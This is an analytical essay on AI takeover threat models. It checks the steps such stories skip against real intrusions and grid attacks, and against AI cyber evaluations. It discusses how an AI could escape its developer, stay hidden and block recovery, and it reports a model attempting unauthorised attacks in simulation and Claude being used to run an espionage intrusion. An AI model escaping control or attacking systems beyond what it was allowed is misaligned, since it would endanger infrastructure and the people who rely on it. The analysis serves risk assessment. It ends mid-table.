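The attacker needs code running on a machine inside the network, or a login that works there. In two large collections of real cases, the most common way to get one was to exploit a vulnerability. Mandiant traced 32% of intrusions to an exploit and 11% to voice phishing, in which a caller talks someone into helping. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, attributes 31% of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities.

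An attacker can often use a flaw that is already known. Verizon studied vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be exploited. A week after an organisation's scanners detected them, 60% to 70% were still open, and the median time to fix one completely was 43 days. Attackers move faster, and the security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that Chinese groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of somebody publishing a demonstration. Kutscher estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, a week before the patch comes out.

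Skill therefore reduces the need for knowledge more than any other demand at this stage, and Guru and colleagues already describe an AI model whose ability to find and exploit flaws approaches that of the best human researchers. But the flaw has to be on a machine that the attacker can reach. If a company's only weak server has no connection to the outside, the attacker needs another route to that server, however well it understands the flaw.

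Investigators sometimes can't explain how an attacker got in either. After five months of work with outside experts, SolarWinds had narrowed the entry point in its own breach to three likely possibilities: a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. A coder would have to mark that account "compressed".

### Permissions

Privilege escalation should leave the attacker with an account, key or token that the next system will accept. Many of these are exposed by their owners' carelessness. Verizon found that companies' outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts. It also found that credential misuse began only 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%, so a coder who looks for stolen passwords only under Entry will miss most of the cases where attackers use them.

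An AI can search a captured machine for stored passwords in seconds, but the one it needs may not be there. If the only useful account belongs to an administrator who logs in on the first Monday of the month, the attacker has to wait, find another account or trick somebody into granting access. If logging in also requires a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, the attacker needs a device that can receive it. The SolarWinds intruders tried to register a phone of their own for this purpose, which exposed them.

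### Finding the way and spreading

An intruder who has just entered a network doesn't know which machines matter. Internal discovery should produce a map of the systems, the people who run them and any security monitoring. The company's own directories, manuals and email contain most of this information. Orion was an especially good entry point because organisations use it to monitor and manage their other equipment. Even so, the intruders searched for specific keywords, according to FireEye investigators cited by CyberScoop.

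This stage probably favours an AI more than any other, since so much of it is reading. A person might need weeks to go through an IT department's mailboxes. But many searches leave a log entry, and an AI that saves time by opening every file in a company is more conspicuous than one that opens only the ten it needs.

Lateral movement should let the attacker run commands on the machines it wants. Attackers usually do this with administrators' remote tools, shared passwords and existing connections between systems. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that "breakout time", the interval between entering a network and moving to another system, averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds.

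A coder can learn from breakout time when the intruder captured the second machine, but very little about the rest. If an intruder needed 29 minutes for each of a company's 500 servers, capturing them one at a time would take ten days. If the intruder used every captured server to capture another at the same rate, the number would double every 29 minutes and the intruder would have them all in under four and a half hours. Using a central management system could be faster still. Many companies run dozens of virtual servers on each physical machine, and Mandiant warns that intruders who control the software beneath those servers can copy their disks without logging in to any of them.

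Those calculations assume that the intruder can reach every server from some other server and that its credentials work on each one. If the company keeps its payroll machines on a separate network under different accounts, speed doesn't help. The intruder has to go back to the permissions stage, and the coder starts another list.

### Keeping access

Lasting command and control requires a channel for commands and at least one other way in if defenders find the first. Besides the backdoor, the SolarWinds intruders used legitimate credentials, accounts and applications to secure long-term access, and GAO warned in January 2022 that some of this access might remain undiscovered in the affected networks. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy to trigger a "kill switch" in the backdoor's code that stopped it from operating. The intruders lost most of their reach but kept whatever control they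 had built by other means. Mandia says the kill switch didn't remove them from networks they had already infiltrated.

An intruder who wants to hold a network for six months has to stay hidden for six months or be able to survive discovery. Skill can lower each day's risk of discovery. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports that Mandia told senators the intruders spent three hours in the network one day and a couple of hours another, with a week in between. An AI could work just as slowly, but then the takeover story's timetable has to allow for it.

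### How long before anybody notices

The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders hide on network equipment that security software usually doesn't cover, averaged 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so in an average BRICKSTORM case the records of the first ten months would be gone.

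Other measures produce very different figures. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports a mean of 247 days from IBM's 2026 study, but that includes the time to contain the breach. A few very long cases also raise a mean much more than a median. Coders should record what each figure measures along with the figure.

| What happened | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
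| Intruder moves to another system, criminal cases | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| Somebody detects the intrusion, all cases | Median 14 days | Mandiant |
| Somebody detects the intrusion, espionage | Median 122 days | Mandiant |
| Organisation finds and contains the breach | Mean 247 days | ASIS International, citing IBM |

Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, though the ratio is rough because the two figures come from different companies and different sets of victims. Real intrusions support a story in which an AI spreads before the defenders react, and also one in which it goes unnoticed for four months. It is harder to find support for an AI that does both, seizing everything in an hour and staying hidden all year. The spies who stayed hidden longest were more careful than the fast intruders in these figures, who are criminals and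 often want the victim to know. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim 44% of the time.

All of these detection times leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true times may be longer. An AI that was fast and quiet might be missing from the data.

Even if nobody at the company notices an intrusion, someone outside it might. Staff found the first evidence in 52% of Mandiant's cases, while outsiders alerted the company in 34% and the attackers did in 14%. Most SolarWinds victims learned of their break-ins from the police or a business partner.

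### What an AI intruder needs as well

Unlike a human intruder, an AI needs hardware with enough memory to run it, and the choice of hardware affects every later step. If it stays on its developer's machines, the developer can log and cut the connections that carry its commands. If it leaves, it has to copy itself out and find suitable chips. A company's 500 office servers may have none, so the AI could control all of them and still lack a practical place to run. One large model can be spread across many weak machines, but it runs very slowly.

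At $1.35 an hour for an A100, the price used to check Clippy's spending, a copy that needs eight of these chips would cost about $32,000 over the 122 days of a median espionage case. A hundred copies would cost $3.2 million. Finding that money is easier than getting an account in somebody's name, passing the provider's identity checks and paying the bills without anyone questioning them. A story can get past these obstacles by having the AI work for a company that already rents the chips.

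To coordinate, copies also have to share what they find, avoid interfering with each other, and tell genuine messages from ones a defender has forged. They have some advantages over a human team, since they start with the same knowledge and can work around the clock. But their messages create more traffic for someone to notice, and copies that go silent to avoid this may act on old information.

Entering more networks also raises the chance of discovery. If an AI enters 100 networks and has an independent 99% chance of staying hidden in each, its chance of staying hidden in all of them is about 37% (0.99^100). One discovery can then lead to others, as happened when FireEye published signs of the SolarWinds backdoor for everyone to look for. The AI can reduce that risk by making each break-in look different, but this takes more work and coordination. According to CyberScoop, the SolarWinds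 intruders varied their break-ins somewhat by using a specific username and password for every account they breached.

### "It took over the company's servers"

Suppose a story contains the sentence "Over the weekend, it took over the company's servers." The company has the same 500 servers, the AI starts outside with no access, and the weekend lasts 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. The story doesn't explain how the AI took over the servers. The completed list covers every stage up to control of the network.

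| Demand | What the sentence requires | What could supply it | What speed or skill can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A weakness that lets the AI in, a map of the servers, the accounts that manage them, and what monitors them | A known flaw that the company hasn't fixed; its own manuals and email once the AI is inside | A great deal, except for facts that nobody wrote down |
| Access | A weak machine or a login that the AI can reach from outside, a path from there to all 500 servers, administrator rights on them, and a channel back out | An internet-facing server, a supplier's connection, one account that manages everything | Find a route if there is one; create one only where it can find another flaw or trick a person |
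| Time | Everything from entry to the last server in 60 hours, with any research done beforehand | Tools prepared in advance, a central management system | Shorten the searching and spreading, but not the wait for an administrator who is off until Monday |
| Equipment or human hands | Hardware for the AI to run on, a server to send commands from, money for both, perhaps a phone for login codes | Its developer's machines, a rented account, an employee it has fooled | Reduce the amount needed, but not to zero |
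| Exposure | Nobody inside or outside the company stops it before Monday, and it keeps a way back in if somebody finds it later | A thin weekend staff, monitoring that misses some equipment, activity that resembles maintenance | Make each action quieter, though capturing 500 servers in one weekend is hard to do quietly |

Of the entries on the list, access most needs an explanation from the writer, because it depends on how the company set up its network. Two sentences would cover much of the list: "The company had left a known flaw in its remote-login system for a month. The engineer on call that weekend managed every server from one account, and the AI made its changes during maintenance the engineer had scheduled." The coder would still have to ask how the AI got the engineer's password and where the AI was running.

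## What it takes to disrupt physical systems and block their recovery

Some takeover stories begin after the break-in, when vehicles are already crashing and pumps have stopped. RAND, an American policy research organisation, built an exercise that starts this way and ran it four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, Robot Insurgency, and what the players asked for.

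Each run took two hours, and the players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learn that a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators blame autonomous AI agents, which have spread through systems worldwide and begun "taking control of factories" for no known reason.

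The players wanted above all to know who had launched the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent a move on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help in locking down networks. They didn't think the US could do both. They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. In the second turn, they asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care. Their ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

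Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One run had only one person from government. The findings are therefore better evidence of what informed people ask for in such a crisis than of what a real administration would do.

### Coding a story that starts in the middle

The players could question an expert about the events, but Smith and colleagues published only a summary of the scenario, so the coding in the table is based on that summary.

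| Event | Preparation | Entry | Foothold | Privilege | Spread | Concealment | Effect | Recovery denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks vehicles, robots and utilities | Skipped | Skipped | | Skipped | | Compressed | Compressed | |
| Spreads through systems worldwide | | | Skipped | | Compressed | | | |
| Takes control of factories | Skipped | | | Skipped | | | Compressed | |

None of the ten steps has an explanation. Recovery denial is blank because the scenario ends before anybody tries to restore anything. In all four runs, though, the players themselves discussed infrastructure so badly compromised that it might be hard to recover.

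These omissions are fair in a policy exercise, because explaining the break-in would have answered the question the players spent most of the first turn on.

Because of these omissions, a reader can cite Robot Insurgency for what governments lack, but not as evidence that AI agents could seize a factory. The players wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, but the right list depends on how the agents travel. In one run they asked for secure communications because the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, another step nobody explained. The designers also set the crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume vulnerabilities were much the same as today's, so they can't attribute the factory seizures to a changed world.

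Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, criticize AI safety researchers for describing loss of control vaguely. They try to be more specific by imagining a military AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. They go through Lockheed Martin's seven stages and name AI tools or research for each. They call the last stage, actions on objectives, the weakest link, because in 2025 no AI could reliably direct a whole operation. All the physical steps of an attack on a power station would fall under that stage, so their account is least detailed on the attack's physical steps.

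Dubber and Lazar's worked example is an attack on an election. The AI learns that a country's electoral commission prints its voter rolls a week before the vote, and it wipes the records and their backups the day before printing. A coder would mark recovery denial as stated, since the timing explains why the commission can't restore the records before the rolls are due to be printed. Dubber and Lazar expect military AIs to be aimed mainly at electricity, fuel and water, but give no comparable example for any of these.

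They rely on replication to make the threat last. The AI scatters copies of itself across the internet, and defenders can't be sure they have found them all. This explains how the AI survives, but not why a power station stays off, because its owners could disconnect it from the internet and run it locally. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls and non-digital backups for this reason. Replication would still help the AI in a long campaign if it could get back in each time the owners reconnected the station.

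### From the office to the machinery

An attacker who controls a company's office network still has four things to do before it controls the company's machinery.

The attacker has to cross from the company's IT network into its operational technology network. Companies often put a firewall between the two but leave some connections open, for instance so that engineers can work from home or suppliers can maintain their equipment. If there is no connection, the attacker needs a person to carry in a device or physically connect the networks.

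The AI then has to learn how the physical process works. A controller may show only that valve 14 is open. To predict what changing valve 14 will do, the AI has to know what flows through it, what happens downstream, and how quickly. Manufacturers and operators keep much of the documentation private, so an AI may not have seen it in training and may have to find it inside the target company.

The attacker must also be able to give the controller commands, usually through an operator's login or the controller's own password. Some older controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them. If a story mentions such controllers, crossing into the control network is enough to complete this step.

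Finally, safety systems and people can intervene. Protective equipment disconnects a generator that runs too fast, and an operator who hears a pump making a strange noise can walk over and stop it. Most of these protections work by switching things off, so they may help an attacker who only wants to stop the process, but they obstruct one who wants to damage the equipment or run it in an unusual way.

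### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distributors in Ukraine. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) maps the attack onto the two-stage industrial kill chain and finds that the attackers completed every stage. Assante and Lee designed that model and helped write the analysis, so the good fit isn't independent support for the model. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, but the US team couldn't independently examine the technical evidence.

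The attackers began by emailing infected documents to office staff. They stole logins and reached the control networks through the companies' own remote-access systems, which apparently lacked two-factor authentication. They had probably been inside for at least six months before the blackout. The three distributors used three different grid management systems, and the attackers had to learn them all. They also wrote corrupt firmware for the devices that pass commands to the substations. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

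On the day of the attack, several people operated the circuit breakers remotely and struck all three companies within half an hour. They locked the operators out of their workstations and disconnected at least 27 substations. The true number is probably higher, since one distributor alone reported losing 30.

The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They wiped computers, scheduled the backup power for some servers to switch off, and loaded the corrupt firmware so nobody could command the substations remotely. SANS and E-ISAC call this last step "blowing the bridges". The attackers also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

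None of this kept the power off for long. Crews travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. The longest outage, reported by Insurance Journal (2016), affected about 80,000 customers of one distributor. But two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints, and their IT took months to recover fully. A coder should therefore check what "recovery" refers to in a story, because customers can get their electricity back long before the company restores its network.

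### Poland, December 2025

Ten years later, attackers struck several Polish energy sites on one day during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

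At the wind and solar farms, the attackers broke the controllers that the grid operator uses to command each site. The farms kept generating electricity without remote control. Even if all of them had stopped, the Polish grid would have stayed stable.

At the large heat plant, intruders explored the network and stole passwords between March and July, and again late in the year. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same group was responsible both times. On 29 December the attackers launched a program to destroy data, but security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers modified the program and tried again that day, but failed.

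The attackers got further at the smaller plant. They moved from a wind farm's network into a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with its sites. A misconfiguration let any device on that network contact any other, including a heat plant controller that still had its default password. The attackers explored the plant for a week. Then they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

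The staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in its network. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant's owner at first blamed maintenance contractors.

The next table puts this attack beside the Ukrainian one in the columns used for the stories.

| Column | Ukraine, 2015 | Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 |
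|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Learned three grid management systems; wrote and probably tested firmware | Explored the plant's network for a week |
| Entry | Infected documents sent to office staff | A wind farm's firewall, reachable from the internet |
| Foothold | The companies' own remote access, for six months or more | A connection through one controller, for eleven days |
| Privilege | Stolen staff logins | A default password |
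| Spread | From the office network to the control network | From the wind farm through a private mobile network |
| Concealment | Posed as authorised users; deleted some logs | Wrecked the controller they had come through |
| Effect | Opened breakers at 27 or more substations | Stopped a turbine and a water treatment system |
| Recovery denial | Wiped computers, corrupted devices, cut backup power | Locked controllers, made network devices unreachable |
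| How people recovered | Closed the breakers by hand within six hours | Reset the controllers and reloaded their programs |

All eight columns have an entry, which suggests they suit real attacks on physical systems as well as stories. By contrast, CERT Polska's ATT&CK tables for the first group of sites split the attackers' efforts to delay recovery among three tactics.

CERT Polska's analysts reconstructed the smaller attack by working backwards from the stopped controllers, much as a coder works backwards from a story's last event. This took more than three months because the attackers had destroyed the most useful evidence. The analysts believe this was the first recorded attack through a private mobile network. A coder who read a story in November 2025 about an AI reaching a heat plant through a wind farm might have called the route far-fetched.

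The case also suggests that the quick attribution the RAND players wanted may be hard to get. A month after the attack, which was limited and carried out by humans, specialists still disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group known as Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) connects with Russia's Federal Security Service. The same article reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence.

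### Disrupting, destroying, operating and holding

Writers often say that an AI "takes over" a power grid or a factory, which can mean at least four things.

| Outcome | What the attacker achieves | Precedent in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting | The process stops, or its owners lose control of it for a time | Ukraine and the smaller Polish plant |
| Destroying | Equipment or data needs replacing | Communication devices in Ukraine, controllers in Poland |
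| Operating | The process does what the attacker wants it to do | Ukraine, for as long as it took to open the breakers |
| Holding | The attacker goes on operating it while the owners try to take it back | None |

The equipment these attackers destroyed was small and replaceable. Damaging a generator is harder. In a 2007 test, US government researchers wrecked one through its controls, but they had switched off all the protective equipment first. In 2016 attackers cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. They also tried to disable protective devices, so that restoring the power might damage the equipment, but failed because of errors in their software.

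An AI that seizes infrastructure in a story has to achieve the last two outcomes. An attacker can open a breaker with one command, but to run an electricity network it has to respond to changes in demand, broken equipment and bad weather for as long as it wants the network to work. The AI in Robot Insurgency takes control of factories, presumably because it wants them to make something. It would then need raw materials, repairs, and workers who obey it or robots that can replace them. The factories' owners could still cut off the electricity or lock the gates.

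The methods that delayed recovery in Ukraine and Poland would also hinder an AI that wanted to stay in charge. The attackers in Ukraine corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so they couldn't command the substations either. The attackers in Poland wrecked the controller that connected them to the heat plant. Both groups were leaving, so they no longer needed that access. An AI that intends to run the plant has to keep the owners out and its own connection open, and a takeover story should explain how it does both.

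The lack of precedent is only weak evidence that attackers can't keep control of a physical system. The attackers in these cases wanted to do damage, and a government that had quietly kept control of a foreign plant would have no reason to announce it. Still, a writer who has an AI black out a city can point to similar real attacks on a smaller scale. If the AI instead runs the city's grid for a month against the engineers' wishes, the writer has to explain how. *AI 2027* doesn't need such an explanation, because people give Agent-5 the factories.

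### Ten days at Maersk

The shipping company Maersk came closer to permanently losing its systems than either set of energy companies did. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked targets in Ukraine with NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroys data. It spread far beyond those targets and did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide. At Maersk, it infected ports and offices in more than 120 countries, according to Deloitte, the consulting firm that helped with the recovery.

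After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had to install 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, and did it in ten days, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, says in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. CIO Dive reports that Snabe also said the job would normally take at least six months, and that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% while it worked almost without IT. Staff handled transactions by hand. SC Media puts the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

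The company's chairman gave these figures at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and they may overstate how well the company did. Deloitte describes a team that grew over "days and weeks" to more than 130 people working in shifts, so some of the work probably continued after the tenth day. Even so, the company kept moving most of its freight after losing most of its computers.

Maersk was also lucky. It had backups of most individual servers from three to seven days before the attack, but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that record which users may access which systems. Each one held a copy of the others' data, and the company had assumed it would never lose them all at once. NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, according to Smarter MSP, a site for IT service companies.

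Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), quoting WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), describes how the copy reached the recovery team in England. The connection from Ghana was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes would have taken days. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

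A capable AI might have done better than NotPetya, which spread without a plan. It could have learned that the domain controllers had no separate backup, noticed that one was missing, and waited for the power to return. But however skilled it was, it could not have erased a machine that was switched off. Losing the surviving copy would not have destroyed Maersk either. The company would still have had its server backups, ships and staff, but it would have taken longer to rebuild, and nobody knows how much longer.

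### What a story must add for recovery to fail

As with the water company's pumps, the AI has to block every method of recovery that would be enough by itself. The story needs a sentence or two about each method in the next table, unless the writer has already ruled that method out.

| How people could recover | What the story must add |
|---|---|
| Restore from backups | The AI reached every useful copy, including those offline, or spoiled them long before the attack |
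| Replace the machines | Replacements are unavailable, or the AI can compromise them as fast as people install them |
| Work by hand | The process is too fast or too dangerous for manual control, or too few people still know how to run it |
| Bring in outside help | Attacks on many sectors at once keep the engineers and spare parts busy elsewhere |
| Remove the intruder and rebuild | The AI has other access that nobody finds, as state hackers have kept for long periods in foreign infrastructure |
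| Disconnect the site or cut its power | The owners won't do it, can't reach the switch, or depend too much on what the AI provides |
| Shut down the computers running the AI | The AI has hardware and electricity that its opponents can't cut off |

Some of these demands conflict. If the AI attacks every sector at once, its opponents can get less help, but it has to learn more unfamiliar systems and is more likely to be caught while preparing. Kevin Mandia, the former FireEye chief, expects a major attack to concentrate on a few targets or one industry. In Axios' *The Big One*, he says it makes "no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything." An AI attempting a takeover might have a reason to attack everything, since it wouldn't be saving resources for a later war. In the same article, the former US defense secretary Leon Panetta worries that AI could help attackers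 disable backup systems as well as cut the power. Doing both would meet the first demand but not the others.

In a takeover story, recovery can also fail because people are afraid to attempt it. In 2021 criminals encrypted the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They didn't touch the systems that run the pipeline, but the company shut it down for six days because it couldn't tell how far they had got. An AI could exploit the same uncertainty without controlling any physical systems. But fear fades as investigators learn more, so the AI has to keep giving them new reasons to be afraid.

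Claims about slow recovery can mislead if they don't distinguish restoring a service from repairing the systems behind it. Leo Simonovich, a vice president at Siemens Energy, an equipment maker that also sells security services to infrastructure companies, warns in the electricity industry magazine POWER that AI can exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while those companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. Cleaning up a network may well take months, as it did in Ukraine, but the Ukrainian customers had their electricity back the same day. To take over, an AI has to prevent both kinds of recovery, or at least whichever one would defeat its plan.

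### Filling in the steps for a grid

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, could be a starting point for filling in the missing steps. In the scenario, malware damages 50 generators in the eastern United States and removes about 10% of the generating capacity, and the whole eastern grid fails. Half the power is back within three days and 90% after three weeks. Direct losses are about $130 billion.

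According to a threat model from early 2025, made to judge how much AI would help such an attacker, breaking 50 generators in this scenario would not delay recovery for long. When a grid fails, protective equipment disconnects most generators before they are damaged, and operators can usually restart them within a day. With 50 generators broken, 90% of the capacity would remain. On this reasoning, an attacker who wanted to keep half the power off for more than a day would have to damage around 400 generators, well over half of the 676 large ones on the eastern grid. That estimate is rough and assumes that operators reconnect as soon as they can.

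Lloyd's scenario attributes the delay in restoring power partly to reluctance to reconnect plants before anyone knows what broke the generators. The most plausible version of the threat model needs fewer compromised machines, but the attacker strikes again just as the power is returning. The authorities, who rushed the first restoration, then insist on inspecting every plant before they reconnect it. This version explicitly includes recovery denial, which depends on hidden access surviving the first clean-up and on how officials behave when frightened.

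The threat model explains much more than Robot Insurgency does. It discusses how attackers would learn the grid's layout, why they would need spare back doors, and why defenders are most likely to catch them during the long wait before the attack. It only partly explains how attackers would get in. Similar equipment at many companies would let them reuse some methods, but the model doesn't show how anybody could enter enough separate companies without one of them raising the alarm. It also leaves open whether a cyberattack can put a large generator or transformer out of action for weeks. Its author guessed that the chance of such an attack was between 0.1% and 1% a year. That guess depends on the AI systems of the time, which were much worse at hacking than today's.

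Even if every step worked, the attack would only cause disruption and some destruction. Nobody in the scenario operates the grid on the attacker's behalf, and most of the power is back after three weeks. An AI that used a blackout as part of a takeover would have to finish whatever it was doing within those three weeks, on computers that still had electricity.

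## Checking each demand against what AI systems have done

Once a coder has listed what each unexplained step demands, they can compare the list with what AI systems have done. They give each demand one of three marks.

| Mark | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | An AI did it without a person directing it, against a target about as well defended as the one in the story |
| Partly met | An AI did it, but with a person directing it, against an easier or simulated target, or from access that somebody had given it |
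| Untested | No published case or test shows an AI doing it |

A failed attempt also goes under "untested", with the model's name and the date, because it may reveal little about the next model. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that this Anthropic model couldn't complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its ability to attack the machinery remained unknown. In May, a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

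The coder also records the target's defences, because an attacker's success can depend heavily on them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes experiments in which AI defenders tightened a simulated network's security, watched for intruders and responded to them. Attacking AIs then succeeded between 0 and 55% of the time, depending on the scenario.

Third, the coder should record human help. A person who chooses the target, hands over a login or restarts an AI that is stuck has met part of the demand for it. Testers also often switch off the safeguards that make a public model refuse to hack. This is reasonable when testing ability, but the coder should note it because the AI in the story may still have its safeguards.

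Some tests measure what an AI will try rather than what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But other AI models simulated the whole environment, including the results of each action. An attack that succeeds in simulation might fail on a real network, so the finding doesn't change any mark.

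### What 832 banned accounts can show

The Anthropic study by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its AI, Claude, for malicious cyber activity. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations.

The accounts used AI for all 14 tactics in the then-current version of ATT&CK, but very unevenly. About 69% of them used it to develop tools, mostly malware, and 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of the observations, or roughly 97, an average of fewer than two per account. Privilege escalation made up 2.4% of the observations, and exfiltration and impact 2.8% each.

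The sample can't show that AI is bad at moving through networks. Anthropic may have banned some attackers before they got that far, and others may have had tools that already worked and didn't need AI's help. ATT&CK also lists far more techniques for evasion than for lateral movement, so an action has more chances to count as evasion. The sample leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch, those who used another company's model, and banned accounts whose activity was documented too thinly to map.

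The study can show that somebody has used AI for a given tactic. It doesn't generally show whether the attack worked, and a person usually chose what to ask the AI for. So an entry in this data, by itself, supports "partly met" at most.

Changes over time are a little more informative. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. Requests related to exploring a network from inside became more common, while requests for developing tools became less common.

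### An attack with no entry in ATT&CK

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found that it had no entry for what made the most dangerous attackers dangerous, which was using an AI to run the stages one after another and decide for itself what to do next.

Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and had it carry out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration. Claude ran the commands itself and decided in real time what data to collect.

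GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but an analyst could not have identified it by counting its ATT&CK techniques. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median was 16 techniques, but several accounts rated low risk used more than 30.

The eight columns have the same gap. They record which steps an attack needs but not who decides to take them, so the coder has to record who decides under "human help". In GTG-1002's case, people built the system and started it, so its steps count as "partly met", although the AI did much more of the work than in a typical banned account. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover this kind of behaviour.

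### Which steps are expensive

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to rate how difficult each stage of a cyberattack is. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, to choose seven representative types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of attacking websites.

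To find bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 major attacks, including SolarWinds, NotPetya and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. For each stage, they estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of average skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

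Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks, reconnaissance in seven, and installation in only two. Actions on objectives was a bottleneck in five, at an average cost of $525,000, or $16,500 without SolarWinds.

These estimates come from a few people at one company, and only one or two of them initially assessed each attack. The estimates measure effort rather than exposure, so a coder can use them only to decide which demands to check first.

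Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It solved only one of the 12 hard ones, often failing because it made simple errors in commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that didn't work. They concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities.

That result is now out of date. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular (the new name of Pattern Labs, which supplied the earlier challenges), covers the same three kinds of challenge: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the challenges differ and "at least once" allows for failed attempts, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain much of it.

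Irregular also tests whether models can find unknown flaws (zero-days) in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Finding zero-days is part of the preparation that Google's experts considered most expensive. An AI has therefore made some of that work much cheaper, though perhaps not against the hardest targets.

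### The UK's simulated networks

Separate challenges don't show whether an AI can get from one stage to the next. The AI Security Institute therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack by itself.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reproduces a chart that divides the steps into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, which the institute reported on in December 2026, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route for the AI to find.

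| Network | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
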